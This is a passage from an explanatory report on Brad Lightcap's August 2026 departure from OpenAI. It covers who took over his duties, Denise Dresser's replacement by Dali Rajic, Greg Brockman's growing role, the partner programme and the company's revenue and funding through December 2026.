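His remark about things "the world will need to get right" could refer to safety. Even if his venture works on safety, that would not imply he disagrees with OpenAI, since such work can complement what OpenAI builds.

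The idea that Lightcap left over a disagreement about business direction is no better supported. OpenAI cut back side ventures in the spring, including Sora, hardware and scientific research, according to 智东西. Peebles and Weil worked on projects it cut back, but Lightcap had spent years on the enterprise business, which the company was moving towards.

He may still have disagreed with colleagues in private about a particular deal, Brockman's growing power or the date of the IPO. Such disputes are common among executives and often stay secret, but no evidence of one has become public.

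### What is known about his venture?

Lightcap promised in August to share more "soon". By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public announcement of the venture's name or purpose, and no report of investors or hires. It is also unclear whether the venture is a company.

Weil's experience suggests that Lightcap's silence is not unusual. Weil announced his exit from OpenAI on April 17 and introduced his company, Warp Sciences, about six months later, on October 22. By then it had raised $215 million at an $865 million valuation to build an automated laboratory in the United States for drug chemistry that companies now outsource to China, according to *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Lightcap took as long, his announcement would come in February 2027.

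Founders often keep quiet while they recruit and negotiate with investors. Lightcap also stayed at OpenAI for some weeks after August 11, so he has probably had less than four months to work on the project full time. He may have changed his plans since then, but he has not said so publicly.

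## What did OpenAI lose, and who took over his work?

Other executives already ran most of what Lightcap had built, so his resignation did not leave OpenAI without a head of sales, finance or government work. But it lost its usual negotiator of complex deals, who had worked with Altman for about ten years. Two days later, OpenAI replaced Denise Dresser, who had inherited his sales teams, and that disrupted the commercial side more than his exit did.

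### Who does his old jobs now?

| Work | Before August 11 | Late August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Dresser, under Brockman | Dali Rajic, from August 24 | Rajic, with Brian McCarthy in charge of worldwide sales |
| Partner programme | Colleen Kapase and Philip Larson | Kapase and Larson | No known change |
| Government work | Jason Kwon's strategy organisation | Kwon's organisation | No known change |
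| Finance | Sarah Friar | Friar | No known change |
| Complex deals and investments | Lightcap | Lightcap, while he handed over | Unclear |
| OpenAI's work on the Deployment Company | Lightcap | Lightcap, while he handed over | Unclear |
| OpenAI Startup Fund | Lightcap | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chief operating officer | Vacant since April | Vacant | Apparently still vacant |

McCarthy came from SpaceX in September to fill the new post of vice president of worldwide sales, according to *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales* (Forlini, 2026). Rajic also recruited two sales executives from the data company Snowflake.

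On November 2, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Army secretary, to advise on national security. OpenAI described the role as newly created, and its duties are narrower than the government work Lightcap gave up in April. Chris Lehane leads global affairs (Constantin, 2026, *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*).

Who took over the three jobs Lightcap still held in August is less clear. OpenAI's announcement of Rajic's appointment does not mention them, and neither Axios nor Open Magazine named a successor. Ian Hathaway, who reportedly ran the Startup Fund with Lightcap, is a likely candidate to keep running it. Dresser had represented OpenAI at the Deployment Company's launch, so Rajic may have inherited that work along with Dresser's teams. Who manages the relationships with Microsoft and Apple is also unclear.

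OpenAI does not appear to have appointed a new COO. Its best-known hires since September have gone into sales, national security and communications. Brockman has taken on much of a COO's work.

### What OpenAI told Reuters

OpenAI told Reuters that Lightcap had moved away from managing its larger organisations day to day before he announced his exit, and that it did not expect his departure to affect its teams. *Top OpenAI Executive Brad Lightcap Departs After Nearly Eight Years* (Ticong, 2026) and Open Magazine both relayed the statement.

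The first part is well supported, because by August Lightcap had not run the commercial teams or the government work for four months. A salesperson seeking approval for a discount would have asked the same people on August 12 as on August 10.

The second part was a forecast about teams, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to sound calm while it prepared for an IPO. The departure of an executive who negotiates deals can be a loss even if every team stays intact, because some of his value lies in who trusts him and what he remembers.

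Of the things OpenAI lost, Lightcap's relationship with Altman is the best documented. He had been one of Altman's closest confidants since OpenAI's early days, according to CNBC reporting that 王 cited. Altman also repeatedly gave him important jobs. Rajic has years of experience running sales organisations but can't have the same history with Altman.

The evidence about investors is more indirect. Lightcap usually negotiated for OpenAI, and he knew in detail who owned its shares. Someone with that knowledge can help years later if OpenAI and an investor disagree about a clause, because the contract contains the final wording but usually not what each side gave up to get it. However, no investor has said publicly that Lightcap was the reason they backed or trusted OpenAI.

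The argument that OpenAI lost relationships when Lightcap left is weakest for large customers. Lightcap spoke for OpenAI when it announced deals with news publishers, and as COO he must have met many corporate executives. But account directors handled the contracts, and by the summer of 2026 Dresser was the executive visiting clients. Few customers probably still thought of Lightcap as their main contact.

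He also remained available, at least during the handover. He can answer questions about old deals by phone, but that is a poor substitute for having him negotiate new ones, especially once he has his own venture with different interests.

### Two days later, his successor left too

On August 13, OpenAI (2026) announced that Rajic would become chief revenue officer and that Dresser would leave after a transition period. Dresser wrote on LinkedIn that she had made a "difficult decision" to pursue other opportunities, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence*. She had been filling in for both Lightcap and Simo since April. OpenAI had also made her its main public voice on business customers, and she had recently interviewed Altman on stage at a company event.

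OpenAI's reassurance about Lightcap's departure depended on his having already handed over his work, but Dresser, who had received most of it, was now leaving too. Losing only one of them would have been easier to absorb, because OpenAI would still have had someone with experience running the commercial side. Dresser had been doing Lightcap's job for four months, and he had done it before her.

A large customer that began negotiating with OpenAI in March 2026 would have seen the top commercial job pass from Lightcap to Dresser in April and from Dresser to Rajic in August. An American customer would probably also have lost Kaylin Voss, the head of sales in the Americas, who resigned soon after Dresser.

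Lightcap and Dresser both stayed for a few weeks, and Rajic started on August 24, so he may have been able to question both of them. Brockman had overseen the revenue organisation since early July. Most of the sales staff also stayed. *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI’s new chief revenue officer?* (Forlini, 2026) gives the size of Dresser's commercial organisation as roughly 1,200 people. Lightcap's go-to-market team had more than 700 in mid-2025, though the two counts may not cover the same jobs.

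Current and former employees told Forlini that OpenAI had changed constantly for several years and that keeping up was exhausting. The company replied that it had many capable senior leaders.

In its announcement, OpenAI credited Dresser, who had been there for about eight months, with having "built the team" and established the commercial foundation of the business. Two days earlier, Lightcap had claimed credit for the "first versions" of the sales and partnerships teams. Both claims have some truth in them, but OpenAI's announcement does not mention Lightcap, even though it came in the same week that he left.

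### A different way of selling

Rajic's arrival may change how OpenAI sells. Under Lightcap, salespeople worked without quotas or commission, and their managers had broad freedom. Rajic, who came from Wiz, has a reputation for strict measurement.

He follows the MEDDPICC sales method, which three salespeople at the software company PTC created in 1996. The name stands for metrics, economic buyer, decision criteria, decision process, paper process, identify pain, champion and competition. A salesperson selling ChatGPT to a bank would need to find out how much money the product could save, who controls the budget, how the bank will judge the product, who has to approve the purchase and what the bank's lawyers need to sign. They would also need to know which problem hurts the bank most, which employees will argue for the purchase and who is competing for the contract.

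A manager can then use gaps in the answers to predict which deals are likely to fail. For instance, if nobody who controls the bank's budget has seen the product, the salesperson probably shouldn't promise a signature this quarter. Rajic also tracks early signs of how a new salesperson is doing, such as first meetings and demonstrations. A former colleague told Forlini that people who fall short are moved out quickly.

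This would appeal to OpenAI because shareholders in a public company punish missed forecasts, and OpenAI's forecasting seems to have needed work. A former employee said Dresser had pushed to set up reliable, detailed reporting, which suggests that the sales organisation didn't have enough of it when she joined in December 2025, while Lightcap still oversaw sales. That is understandable in a team that spent its first years answering thousands of enquiries a day, but it means some of what Lightcap left behind needed replacing whether or not he stayed.

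### Brockman moves into the business

Brockman decided to hire Rajic, whom the OpenAI investor Josh Kushner had introduced to the company, according to Forlini. Brockman would probably not have made this decision a year earlier. He told reporters at a roundtable in July that he had spent the previous year focused on computing and on building the models, Axios reported. He was now concentrating on what he called the "compute-powered economy". One of Axios' sources said he was meeting more customers and teams than ever before and described him as "a founder in founder mode", a Silicon Valley phrase for a founder who gets involved in details that other chief executives would delegate.

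The biggest change came when Simo gave up her full-time job in July. According to *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* (Hinchliffe, 2026), two-thirds of the company had reported up to her, and Brockman took over many of her responsibilities, while others went to Kwon and Friar. Brockman also oversees product development. In November OpenAI hired Jill Hazelbaker, the president of Uber, as chief corporate affairs officer, reporting to Brockman. Her role includes "partnerships", but this probably does not mean the commercial partnerships Lightcap used to manage, since the rest of her role covers communications, reputation and the company's brand.

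Brockman therefore oversees more of the company than Lightcap ever did as COO. This helps continuity, because he co-founded OpenAI and knows its technology, and it lets customers speak to someone with the authority to make promises. It also leaves the company dependent on one person for products, sales and communications while it prepares to list its shares.

On December 3 Brockman sent staff a memo that made "time-discounted revenue" the company's most important measure, ahead of weekly users. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) described the memo, drawing on Bloomberg. Under this measure, money counts for more the sooner it arrives. Suppose OpenAI discounts future revenue by 50 percent a year, a made-up rate. A project expected to bring in $100 million in two years is worth about $44 million today, while one expected to bring in $60 million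 in six months is worth about $49 million, so OpenAI should prefer the smaller, faster project. Brockman told staff to plan around six months instead of two years, though he made exceptions for some long-term bets, such as drug development.

### Had partnerships outgrown him?

The partner programme is a useful test of OpenAI's claim that its teams could manage without Lightcap, who had overseen partnerships for years. The partnerships should have suffered after he left if they had depended on him personally, but carried on if OpenAI had turned them into a programme with its own managers, budget and rules.

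OpenAI formally launched the programme in June 2026, two months after Lightcap stopped being COO, and committed $150 million to it. Consultancies, technology companies and data companies can join to sell and install OpenAI's products. Kapase, the vice president for global partnerships, and Larson, who runs the OpenAI Partner Network, manage it. Kapase previously led partner programmes worldwide at Google Cloud. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026), an article in the trade publication CRN, covers Kapase's move to OpenAI.

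The programme has three tiers: Select, Advanced and Elite. Partners move up by selling more, proving their technical skill and gaining experience installing the products. Qualified partners can also sell alongside OpenAI's staff. A consultancy that wants to help a hospital group adopt ChatGPT therefore has published rules to follow and a manager to call, and does not need to know a senior OpenAI executive.

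OpenAI wants to train 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026, about 250 for every member of its own commercial organisation. If it started from zero in June, it would have to certify more than 40,000 a month. The target is only a rough guide to success, since a consultant can pass a course without ever installing anything for a customer. Spending the whole $150 million on training would provide $500 per consultant, which might pay for an online course but not for months of supervised work. OpenAI also has a pilot scheme, Forward Deployed Experts, that gives some experienced practitioners closer access to its technical teams.

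The programme passes the test on management. Its leaders, budget and rules were in place before Lightcap resigned, and Ticong found no sign that his exit had changed anything for partners, though she was writing only a day later, too soon to see much. That same week, IBM agreed to sell industry-specific AI products jointly with OpenAI, Fortune reported. The two companies must have been negotiating for some time, but the departures did not stop them from reaching a deal.

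The programme had also moved away from Lightcap's stated preference for specialist AI firms over established consultancies, since OpenAI now planned to certify hundreds of thousands of consultants.

The test does not cover the biggest partners, such as Microsoft, which has a one-off agreement with OpenAI worth billions of dollars rather than a standard Elite-tier contract. Such agreements depend more on the people who negotiate them than on the rules of a partner network, so any loss from Lightcap's departure would more likely show up in them.

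### How has the business done since August?

OpenAI grew quickly in the summer of 2026 and then stalled in the autumn.

| Period | Result |
|---|---|
| July | Annualised revenue from businesses rose 32 percent in a month |
| August 13 | More than 2 million businesses and 1 billion weekly users |
| By August 24 | Businesses brought in more revenue than consumers |
| July to September | Annualised revenue from businesses doubled |
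| End of November | Total annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier |
| Early December | 1.2 billion weekly users |

OpenAI announced in August that its number of business customers had doubled in a year. Business revenue passed consumer revenue earlier than the company had planned. In November, Brockman said businesses now supplied most of the revenue and named the programming tool Codex as a key reason, Kitson reported. He also called the first half of 2026 quite hard for the company, according to *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经).

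The first sign of trouble was an October report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion below earlier estimates. The report helped push the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American stock index, down 1.25 percent in a day, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026).

Then in December The Wall Street Journal reported that annualised revenue had not grown for two months and was about 20 percent below OpenAI's internal target, which implies a target of around $62 billion. According to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), the Journal's sources blamed this at least partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI pointed instead to its growth in the third quarter, its advertising business and its cybersecurity products.

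OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates these annualised revenue totals. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), the company adds income from current subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. If so, a few unusually busy or quiet weeks of API use could change the figure even if no customer signed or cancelled a contract.

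OpenAI's standing against Anthropic is mixed. Anthropic overtook it in revenue in the second quarter. In mid-September, data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, showed businesses spending more on OpenAI's Astra model than on Anthropic's Fable. The comparison covers only Ramp's customers and leaves out Anthropic's other models. In November Anthropic went public first, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and by December 4 its shares traded 45 percent above their initial price.

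OpenAI still plans to list in 2027, but raising money before then has become harder. By early December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having cut both figures since November. That valuation is still almost 50 percent above the one in the August share sale. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in 2026, but a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years at that rate.

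### Can the results show what his exit cost?

There is little evidence that losing Lightcap caused the trouble with the funding round, though complex investments were his speciality. Slower revenue growth would make investors hesitate whoever was asking them for money, and Anthropic had just given them another way to invest in a leading AI company. Lightcap's part in OpenAI's earlier funding rounds is not well documented, and Friar, who runs the company's finances, was still there.

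The growth figures are also hard to attribute to one person. Annualised revenue from businesses grew 32% from June to July, and by the end of September it was about double its June level. Roughly a third of that increase came before Lightcap or Dresser announced they were leaving. Lightcap had not run sales since April, so the summer's growth is weak evidence of whether OpenAI needed him in August.

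Large contracts also take months to close. Work on a contract that OpenAI signed in October would usually have started between April and June, when Dresser ran sales, and work on one signed in July could have started under Lightcap. Most of the big deals Rajic's team began in September would close in 2027. API revenue can change within days of a rival releasing a better model. A monthly total combines API revenue with contracts begun under different leaders.

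The August figure for businesses has the same problem. OpenAI added about a million businesses in the year to August 2026, and Lightcap was COO for almost eight of those twelve months. But most businesses sign up without a salesperson, so their number depends far more on the product and its price than on who was COO.

OpenAI could make a better estimate from its own records by checking whether the customers and investors Lightcap dealt with personally became slower to renew or invest after August, compared with similar ones he never met. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because OpenAI has not published a list of the relationships he handled.
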